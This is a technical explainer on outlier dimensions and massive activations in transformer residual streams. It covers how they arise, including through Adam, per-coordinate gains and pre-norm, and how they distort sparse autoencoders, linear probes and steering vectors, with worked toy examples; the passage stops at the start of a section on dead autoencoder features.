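# How outlier dimensions in the residual stream affect sparse autoencoders, probes and activation steering

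## The residual stream, its outliers and the three tools

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word) of its input. In most trained transformers, a few fixed entries of this vector are far larger than the rest, in some models thousands of times larger. Three of the most common tools in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, work directly on the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders split the vector into simpler parts, linear probes test whether it holds a given piece of information, and steering vectors change it to change the model's output. The outliers matter because all three tools use lengths, variances or weighted sums, where one very large entry can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

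A transformer starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has d = 768; Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096. Each layer then applies an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP or feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step from one block to the next as

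h(i+1) = h(i) + F(RMSNorm(h(i))), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

F is the block, and RMSNorm rescales the vector to length √d before the block receives it. The running sum is not rescaled, so a large value that an early block adds remains in the stream until a later block adds a value of the opposite sign. Most recent open models use this arrangement, called pre-norm.

A coordinate is one entry of the residual-stream vector. It differs from a neuron, which is a hidden unit inside an MLP block whose value passes through a nonlinear function. An activation is the whole residual-stream vector at one token, unless another meaning is clear from context.

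An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are consistently far larger than those of other coordinates over many tokens. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can depend heavily on a few of them. In BERT-base, an early language model with d = 768, coordinates 308 and 381 stand out in layer after layer, and up to 95% of tokens have abnormally large values there. In the related model RoBERTa, setting the 48 normalization parameters behind the outliers to zero raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random parameters gave a loss of 2.00. Researchers mainly attribute the concentration of large values on single coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm.

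### What the tools compute

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the common TopK form. After subtracting the average activation, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)), x̂ = Dz + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every entry of the dictionary a score for the activation x. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the others. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction of length one. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its score, plus the bias b_dec. A feature is one such direction with its score. Delisle and Tan give their autoencoders 4d features (16,384 for Llama-3.1-8B) and allow at most 64 to be active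 at any token. ReLU autoencoders omit TopK and instead add a penalty on the sum of the scores to the loss.

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² in either form. The usual quality score, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), divides this error by the variance of the activations. Squared error weights all coordinates equally, so a coordinate that varies by 100 can contribute 10,000 times as much error as one that varies by 1.

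A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·x + b, with one weight for each coordinate of the activation x, and compares the result with a threshold or with the results for other classes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) fitted probes at every layer of 25 models to predict, for example, whether a noun is singular or plural, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w to the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it, called the difference in means. Coordinate j contributes w_j·x_j to the total, so a coordinate on a scale a hundred times larger needs a weight a hundred times smaller to have the same influence.

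Steering changes the stream while the model runs by replacing x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. Here too, the vector can be a difference in means. Li and Subramani subtracted the average activation of past-tense words from that of words ending in "-ing". They added the difference to the activation of a word such as "jumped" and checked whether their probe now favored "-ing". If the two averages differ mainly in an outlier dimension, v points mainly along that dimension.

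### Four things that go by the name of outlier

The simplest is a coordinate whose value is large and nearly the same at every token. Such coordinates lengthen the mean offset μ, the average activation vector. Outlier severity, written γ, compares that length with the spread around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. At γ = 10 the part that all tokens share is ten times as long as a token's typical deviation from it. The number has practical use, since it predicts how many features of a sparse autoencoder never activate.

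Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, measure nearly the same thing by R, the length of the mean divided by the root-mean-square length of the activations. Because the average squared length equals ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², R = γ/√(1 + γ²). R never reaches 1. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a γ of about 2.1, and 0.99 to about 7. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained themselves, the mean offset grew during training. In deep layers, the mean's share of the squared size of a typical entry among the largest 0.1% rose from negligible early in training to about 95% by the end.

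A coordinate can also vary widely from token to token, whatever its mean, even zero. The natural measure of this is the coordinate's share of the total variance, σ_j²/‖σ‖². A large variance affects γ only by increasing its denominator.

A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. For a short sentence, a layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. These are on coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest in their example is 2,622, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

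Massive activations and outlier dimensions need not share coordinates. Sun and colleagues (2024) searched two LLaMA2 models for "outlier features" using an older definition by Dettmers and colleagues, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and a quarter of layers, in nearly all sequences. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none was a coordinate with massive activations.

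An outlier can also be a direction instead of a coordinate. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the mean-centered activations vary most, and it need not align with a coordinate axis. w1 is the fraction of the total variance along PC1. If w1 = 0.97, the remaining 3% is the content variance, which must contain most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

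The invented activations below pull the four apart. Each column is a separate toy model with three coordinates, at four tokens.

| | Large mean | Large variance | Massive activation | Dominant PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (101, 1, 1) | (10, 10, 1) | (100, 1, 1) | (11, 10, 9) |
| Token 2 | (101, −1, −1) | (10, −10, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (9, 10, 11) |
| Token 3 | (99, 1, −1) | (−10, 10, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−11, −10, −9) |
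| Token 4 | (99, −1, 1) | (−10, −10, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−9, −10, −11) |
| γ | 57.7 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| w1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

In the "large mean" column, μ = (100, 0, 0) and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so ‖σ‖ = √3 and γ = 100/√3 ≈ 57.7. The deviations from the mean spread evenly over all directions, which gives w1 = 1/3, the lowest value possible with three coordinates. No token stands out from the others.

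In the "large variance" case, the means are zero and the variances are 100, 100 and 1. PC1 can capture only one of the two high-variance directions, so w1 = 100/201 ≈ 0.50. With only one high-variance coordinate, w1 would be close to 1, because w1 is at least the largest coordinate's share of the variance. Several uncorrelated high-variance coordinates keep w1 lower, and a real residual stream has enough dimensions to contain hundreds of them.

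In the last column the variances are 101, 100 and 101, so checking each coordinate separately would reveal no outliers. Yet the four tokens lie almost on one diagonal line. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 300, 2 and 0, so w1 = 300/302 ≈ 0.99.

A massive activation is harder to isolate from the other three kinds of outlier. One value of 100 at one token in four gives its coordinate a variance of 1,888, and PC1 aligns with that coordinate. If the same spike occurs once among 100,000 ordinary tokens, the coordinate's variance falls to 1.1, w1 to 0.35 and γ below 0.001, leaving the massive activation as the only kind of outlier present. In general, a spike of height M at a fraction p of tokens adds pM to the mean and about p(1 − p)M² to the variance. Whatever its height, the spike alone cannot raise γ above √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.09 for one token in 128. Massive activations at rare positions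 therefore raise w1 far more than γ, while constant coordinates raise γ without affecting w1.

A single number for outlier size doesn't show where the outlier occurs, so *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports size and position separately. Its fixed-dimension ratio divides the largest average magnitude of any coordinate by the median over coordinates. Its start-token concentration divides the top coordinate's magnitude at the first token by its magnitude over all tokens. The paper also reports excess kurtosis, a general measure of heavy tails. An ordinary transformer with 290 million parameters had a fixed-dimension ratio of 28.3 and a start-token concentration of 1.01, so its outlier was large and about the same size at the first token as elsewhere. A modified architecture scored 7.0 and 3.36, so its outlier was smaller but concentrated on the first token.

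### How large the outliers are in trained models

Published figures for the size of outliers differ by orders of magnitude between models. Li and Subramani report values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the largest values they report in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40, and these occur only in the final layers. Sun and colleagues (2024) found peaks of 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

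Measures of variance also give different results. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and called the concentration of variance moderate. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17%, and the top five together held about 19%. Delisle and Tan studied ten models and found w1 between 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B. It was 0.97 in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

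Most of the difference between 9% and 97% comes from the choice of layer. Chakraborty and colleagues used last-layer activations by default, while Delisle and Tan used activations from the middle of the network. Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked massive activations across the layers of several models and found that they rise sharply, plateau for a long stretch and then fall abruptly. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 blocks, blocks 8 and 10 add the extreme values, and blocks 54 and 55 add matching values of the opposite sign.

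Delisle and Tan observed the same drop within one model. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the final layer. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar pattern in their layer-by-layer analysis. In all eight of their models, the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over directions, falls to its lower bound in the middle layers and recovers near the end. Even their 9% is about 370 times the 0.024% that each of the 4,096 coordinates would hold under an even split.

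The first token explains much of the contrast between Llama and Qwen. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so other positions in Qwen carry extreme values too. Llama's massive activations sit mainly on a special marker before the first word. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were classifying, so their figure of 30 to 40 for Llama probably excludes the massive activations.

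Their count of principal components fits this reading. At word positions, covering 50–90% of the variance takes hundreds of components in Llama but only one or two in Qwen's middle layers. Llama-3-8B does have massive activations, though. When Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each token in its vocabulary at the first position, 99.77% of the tokens produced one.

Sequence length matters for the same reason. Suppose an ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, in line with what Sun and colleagues (2024) report for LLaMA2-7B, and one coordinate spikes to 2,600 at the first token. The ordinary variance then sums to about 1,000 over 4,096 coordinates. In sequences of 128 tokens, the maximum in Delisle and Tan's data, the spike adds about 52,000 and accounts for 98% of the total variance. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, first tokens make up a smaller share of the data, so the same spike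 adds about 1,650, or 62% of the total.

The last difference between the measures is centering, the subtraction of the mean. A raw maximum such as 8,000 includes any constant part of the value, while w1 and a coordinate's share of the variance exclude it. In the "large mean" column of the table, coordinate 1 holds 99.98% of the summed squares before centering and 33% of the variance after it. Cao and colleagues found that the mean of their Qwen3 activations has a cosine similarity of up to about 0.99 with the leading direction of the uncentered data, so researchers who skip centering will mostly rediscover the mean and may report it as the main axis of variation.

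### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of only 141. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested their role by editing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero sent perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) to infinity and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and changed accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. The model needs these values but not their variation, so they work like the constant b in a linear function Wx + b. An analyst can safely remove them from the input to a probe or an autoencoder, but the model still needs them in the residual stream for its later computation.

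The main known effect of massive activations is on attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token up to that point and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. The head therefore has to assign the weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In practice, much of it goes to an attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention although its content is of little use. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-7B develops massive activations in layer 2 and that, from layer 3 on, most of its attention goes to the two tokens that carry them.

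Sun and colleagues (2026) worked out how the first token comes to have very large values in a few coordinates. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector toward a particular direction s. In one early MLP block, a few output coordinates are roughly proportional to the square of the vector's projection onto s, with a very large multiplier. When a vector lines up with s, these coordinates therefore all become very large, in nearly fixed proportions. The same can happen to periods and line breaks, since they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

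RMSNorm makes the vector passed to the next block almost the same for any token with very large outliers. For example, a token in LLaMA2-7B with values of 2,600 and −1,500 on two coordinates and about 0.2 elsewhere has a length of about 3,000, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/3,000. The two outliers become 55 and −32, and the other 4,094 entries shrink to 0.004, compared with values near 1 in an ordinary token. The token's key is therefore almost the same in every text, and an attention head can learn queries that match this key whenever no other key matches better.

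There is fairly direct evidence that attention sinks do not depend on massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalization, and measured how widespread sinks were with a "sink ratio". The standard pre-norm model had a peak activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio of 46%. Adding a second normalization at each block's output cut the peak to 520 but left the sink ratio at 45%. Replacing RMSNorm with an element-by-element squashing function gave a peak of 153 and a sink ratio of 61%. Perplexity was 10.1 in the standard model and marginally better in both variants. Massive activations are evidently one way of producing sinks that happens to arise in pre-norm training.

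Vemula instead interprets the outliers as functional. On the theory that outliers arise because one stream has to serve as both scratchpad and output, Vemula gave the model a protected second stream for its final answer. The outlier reappeared in the protected stream, on the first token. But the models had only 160 and 290 million parameters, and in the same experiments normalizing queries and keys reduced the fixed-dimension ratio from 28.3 to 6.8 at about the same perplexity. This supports the view that training readily builds a constant signal into the stream, but does not show how large the signal has to be. Architecture seems to determine much of its size. The Gemma-2 models, which also normalize the output of each block, have the two lowest values of w1 in Delisle and Tan's survey.

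## Why outliers lie on single coordinates, and which tools depend on it

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate of the residual stream whose values are large. Some interpretability tools are affected only by the size of those values, while others also depend on the coordinate axes. It is surprising that outliers lie on single coordinates, because the design of a transformer gives the coordinates of its residual stream almost no special role.

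### Rotating a trained network

A trained transformer can carry its residual stream in any rotated set of axes and still compute the same function. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for networks with RMSNorm. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors (and may reflect them) without changing lengths or angles, so that QᵀQ = I. The weights change in two ways:

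- Every matrix that writes to the stream gains a factor Q on the left. Embedding vectors e become Qe, and a block's output matrix W_out becomes QW_out.
- Every matrix that reads from the stream gains a factor Qᵀ on the right. A block's input matrix W_in becomes W_inQᵀ, and the final matrix that produces the predictions changes in the same way.

The stream now starts at Qx instead of x. Since ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖, normalization gives RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). The next block computes W_inQᵀ·Q·RMSNorm(x) = W_in·RMSNorm(x), so its attention scores and neuron values are the same as before. The block's output enters the stream multiplied by Q, like everything already there, and the final matrix cancels the remaining Q. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because that would change the result of their nonlinear function.

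Normalization layers in real models need two changes before the residual stream can be rotated without affecting the output. First, most of them multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does not commute with a rotation, so the gains must be merged into the next W_in. Second, LayerNorm, the older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of a vector's d entries from each entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Because the subtraction is linear, SliceGPT merges it into the matrices that write to the stream. Both changes are made after training, so during training each coordinate still has its own gain parameter.

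*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses the symmetry for quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits and works badly when a few values are huge. It rotates LLaMA2 models with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1/√d. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, but in the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7B it removes the clear outliers from the inputs to the MLP block. Rounding to 4 bits afterwards raises LLaMA2-70B's perplexity by at most 0.47.

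The rotation removes the outliers from individual coordinates without changing the vectors' lengths. For the LLaMA2-7B token described earlier, with outliers of 2,600 and −1,500, it divides each outlier by √4,096 = 64 and adds the result, with varying signs, to every coordinate, so all 4,096 entries end up near ±64 or ±17. The trained model needs the large vector, but the vector doesn't have to lie on two coordinates.

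### What puts the outliers on the axes

If training had no preference among directions, a direction with large activations would almost never line up with a single coordinate. It would contribute about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what makes training prefer some directions. A privileged basis is a set of axes along which activations differ statistically from those along random directions. In their 200-million-parameter model, with d = 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose values exceeded 6 in magnitude on at least one token in a batch of 131,072.

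Their test for special axes is the kurtosis of the d entries in one token's activation, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. Normally distributed numbers give 3. In a high-dimensional space, the entries of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like independent normal draws, so a stream without special axes should average about 3. One dominant entry pushes the value toward d. A value well above 3 means the stream has special axes, but a value of 3 doesn't rule them out, since coordinates that each held a separate, normally distributed feature would also give 3.

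The model's kurtosis was far above 3. After a fixed random rotation, the same activations gave almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and no mean subtraction. It performed equally well, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.
- **Finite precision.** Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small signals on separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the matrices of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss, about 3.02, rose by less than it differs between random seeds.

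They also trained two models with random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applied the same fixed rotation when it read from the stream and its inverse when it wrote, so the weights and the stream used different axes. Kurtosis was about 3 in the stream's axes, but in the weights' axes it was about as high as in the ordinary model. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write had its own rotation, and only small tails remained, even at the inputs of the blocks. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one.

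These results tie the outliers to the axes in which the training program stores the weights, and they suggest that large outliers build up only when many layers share those axes. The Adam optimizer, which depends on those axes, is the strongest remaining candidate for the cause. Elhage and colleagues attribute the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because they reached that conclusion by elimination and could not exclude an unknown mechanism.

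For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam's path, but a general rotation does. If the coordinates are rotated, gradient descent follows the same path, rotated, with or without momentum. So do Muon and Shampoo, two optimizers that work on whole weight matrices.

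Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. This confirms that Adam depends on the choice of axes, but it does not explain the outliers, because the rotation acts inside an attention head rather than on the residual stream.

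Replacing the optimizer is a more direct test. Researchers have trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, even though the SGD model trained about 16 times as long to reach the same loss. The choice of optimizer clearly made the difference in that model. The comparison doesn't explain how Adam moves features onto coordinates, and repeating it at the size of Llama would take a lot of compute because SGD is so slow.

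In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed only the axes in which Adam computes its step, and kept its speed. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes m, v and the step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. They also tested "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention weights so that a head can give every token almost no weight. The table shows their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

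| Optimizer | Attention | RMSNorm gain | Kurtosis | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | single | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | single | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | single | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD | softmax-1 | single | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | single | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 323 | 726 | 27.3 |
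| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 381 | 737 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes outliers. RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients, produces them too. The last two rows show that using one gain per coordinate, as in Llama, brings outliers back even under OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues found heavy tails with Adam and a single gain, so either Adam or per-coordinate gains alone seem to be enough to produce outliers.

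The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, which do not change when the stream is rotated, so the symmetry argument does not explain why it would favor particular coordinates. In a longer-trained GPT-2 of the same size, OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens but only from 515 to 446 at the first token, where most of the remaining outliers were. In a 130-million-parameter Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing at any position, while combining it with softmax-1 reduced kurtosis from 170 to 6.9 at later tokens. Kaul and colleagues describe attention to the first token and outlier activations as unrelated, but the Llama result suggests that the two interact.

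Architecture also matters. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated axes that it adapts during training. They measured outliers with a version of kurtosis that uses each coordinate's root-mean-square value over many tokens and ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d. A standard 125-million-parameter model had a kurtosis of 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. A redesigned block without the standard normalization layers had 12.0 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP. At 7 billion parameters, again with AdamW, the redesigned model peaked below 10, while the standard one averaged over 600 across layers. They therefore attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that scale every weight separately.

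In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) address several of these causes together. They train with Muon, use RMSNorm with a single gain, and add a learned projection that spreads out the large values from the embeddings.

In other experiments, rotating Adam's axes made training worse. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse when a rotation mixed parameters from the whole network. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) confirms this and finds that the effect grows as the rotation mixes parameters from more of the network. When the rotation mixed only weights that enter the same neuron, the results suggested that Adam gains little from scaling those weights separately.

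This largely reconciles the results, because a rotation of the residual stream mixes only weights that enter the same neuron or leave the same neuron, while OrthoAdam uses a separate rotation for each parameter tensor. Adam evidently benefits from some of the network's axes, but there is little sign that it depends on those of the residual stream.

### Size without alignment

Activations can have a kurtosis near 3 and still be large, because the entries of a vector of any length look normally distributed if it points in a random direction. In Kaul and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, with d = 1,024, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced the average largest value at tokens after the first from 3,801 to 333, and kurtosis from 162 to 3.1. The largest of 1,024 normally distributed entries is typically about 3.4 standard deviations in magnitude, so a maximum of 333 implies a standard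 deviation near 97 and a vector length of about 97·√1,024 ≈ 3,100. Without these changes, the vectors were at least 3,801 long. By this rough estimate, the largest value shrank more than elevenfold, while the length may have changed little.

He and colleagues derive an identity that separates the two properties. Let X hold the activations of n tokens as rows of d entries, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let K be their version of kurtosis. Then

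n²d·K + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)²_ij = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)²_ab.

The right side depends only on inner products between tokens a and b, so a rotation doesn't change it. It is large when tokens resemble one another, for example because they share a long mean offset. On the left, the first term measures how unevenly the total size is distributed across coordinates, and the second measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. If all tokens are the same vector, the total is n²d². If that vector lies on one coordinate, K = d and the second term is zero. If a rotation spreads it evenly over all coordinates, K = 1 and the second term makes up almost all of the total.

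Similarity between tokens thus limits how large K can be, and the choice of axes determines how close K comes to that limit. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained with AdamW, K peaked above 1,000 in the layer where tokens were most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8.

### Tools that turn with the data

The corresponding test for an interpretability tool is to multiply every activation by Q and apply the tool again. If the new result is the original result multiplied by Q, the tool depends on the outlier's size, not on whether it lies along a coordinate axis.

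**Sparse autoencoders.** Replace W_enc by W_encQᵀ, D by QD and b_dec by Qb_dec, and leave b_enc alone. The scores do not change, since

W_encQᵀ(Qx − Qb_dec) + b_enc = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc.

ReLU and TopK therefore select the same features, and the reconstruction becomes QDz + Qb_dec = Qx̂. The squared error is unchanged, since ‖Qx − Qx̂‖² = ‖x − x̂‖², and the decoder columns still have length one. Every dictionary for the original data has a rotated version that fits the rotated data equally well. The same holds for ReLU autoencoders, as in *Aligned Training* (2026), because their L1 penalty on the scores does not involve the coordinates of the stream.

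**Probes with an L2 penalty.** Ridge regression minimizes Σ(w·x + b − y)² + λ‖w‖², where y is the label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an orthogonal matrix Q changes each activation from x to Qx, replacing w with Qw leaves both terms unchanged, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x and ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖, so the retrained probe makes the same predictions.

Steering with a **difference in means** has exactly the same effect on the output in a network with rotated weights. The average of Qx is Q times the average of x, so the difference v becomes Qv. Adding it at strength α gives Qx + αQv = Q(x + αv), which is the original steered activation, rotated.

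Rotation also leaves several of the outlier measures unchanged. Outlier severity γ depends on the length of the mean and the total variance, and neither changes. PC1 rotates with the data and keeps its share w1, so the content variance and the fraction of variance unexplained also stay the same. A coordinate's share of the variance and the fixed-dimension ratio do change.

### Steps that depend on the axes

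Some common steps give different results after a rotation:

- Per-coordinate standardization divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. (Whitening along principal components instead uses directions that turn with the data.)
- An L1 penalty on a probe's weights charges Σ|w_j|. A weight vector on one axis costs 1 per unit of length, and one spread evenly over d coordinates costs √d.
- Ranking coordinates by variance, size or probe weight, and then keeping or deleting the top ones, selects different information when the axes change.
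- Training an autoencoder with Adam uses an axis-dependent optimizer on a loss that has no preferred axes.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Tokens 1 and 2 have a property that tokens 3 and 4 lack. Coordinate 1 is an outlier with a variance of 104, and coordinate 2, with a variance of 1, perfectly separates the two pairs. Rotating by 45 degrees sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

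| Token | Property | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (12, 1) | (7.78, 9.19) |
| 2 | yes | (−8, 1) | (−6.36, −4.95) |
| 3 | no | (8, −1) | (6.36, 4.95) |
| 4 | no | (−12, −1) | (−7.78, −9.19) |

The average over all four tokens is zero, so a score above zero counts as "yes". The original difference in means is (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2), which points mainly along the outlier. Each tool gives these results:

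| Tool or step | Original data | Rotated data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, scores | 50, −30, 30, −50 | 50, −30, 30, −50 |
| Ridge probe (λ = 4), scores | 0.61, 0.41, −0.41, −0.61 | 0.61, 0.41, −0.41, −0.61 |
| Autoencoder, lowest mean squared error | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Standardize, then difference in means | 2.46, 1.69, −1.69, −2.46 | 0.93, −0.56, 0.56, −0.93 |
| L1 probe (λ = 4), scores | 0.55, 0.45, −0.45, −0.55 | 0.43, 0.15, −0.15, −0.43 |
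| Delete the coordinate with most variance | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 7.78, −6.36, 6.36, −7.78 |

The difference in means misclassifies tokens 2 and 3 in both columns because of the outlier's size, so rotating the outlier off its axis does not help. The ridge probe classifies the tokens correctly in both columns because its training uses the labels to discount the outlier.

The autoencoder in the table has two features, allows one active feature per token, and has its decoder bias fixed at the mean. Its best feature directions are PC1 and the opposite of PC1. One feature is active at tokens 1 and 3 and the other at tokens 2 and 4, so they encode the sign of the outlier but not the property. Rotation doesn't change this grouping of tokens or the error.

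Standardization corrects the difference in means only when the outlier lies on a single coordinate. The original standard deviations are 10.2 and 1, so dividing by them shrinks the outlier and leaves the useful coordinate unchanged. After the rotation they are 7.1 and 7.4, so dividing by them barely helps. Deleting the top coordinate works in the original data for the same reason, since that coordinate holds 99% of the variance. After the rotation, the top coordinate holds only 52%, and the remaining one mixes the outlier with the property. The L1 probe still classifies all four tokens correctly, but its scores are weaker because the penalty is now larger.

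When Adam trains an autoencoder, its scaling partly cancels the size of an outlier on a single coordinate, but not the size of the same outlier on a diagonal. This difference appears at the first training step. Suppose one feature is active only at token 1 and its reconstruction is still close to zero. Gradient descent moves the feature's decoder column along the error (12, 1), almost parallel to the outlier. On its first step Adam divides each gradient entry by its own magnitude, so it moves the column along (1, 1) instead. In the rotated data the error is (7.78, 9.19), and Adam again moves the column along (1, 1), but in the original axes that direction is (1.41, 0), straight along the outlier. Later steps average over many tokens, which makes the contrast less sharp.

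*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains TopK autoencoders with Adam on unwhitened residual-stream activations from Pythia-70M. Its design also depends on the axes in another way, because a fixed mask determines which coordinates each decoder column can use. To isolate Adam's effect, one could train two copies of a standard TopK autoencoder without such a mask, one on the activations x and the other on the rotated activations Qx, with the starting weights rotated to match. After rotating the second dictionary back, any difference between the two, apart from rounding errors, would come from the optimizer.

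## How a large mean offset produces dead features

A dead feature is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that never activates. It uses memory and computing time but adds nothing to the reconstruction, which leaves fewer directions to represent the activations. If 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, at most 9,600 contribute to the reconstruction.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to the mean offset μ and found that most of the affected features were dead before training began.

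### A constant shift and a varying signal

A feature's pre-activation is its score before ReLU and TopK. When training starts, the biases are zero and the feature's encoder weights w form a random vector of length one, so the pre-activation is w·x. Writing the activation x as the mean plus a deviation gives

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The shift w·μ is the same at every token. The signal w·(x − μ) averages zero and depends on what the token is.

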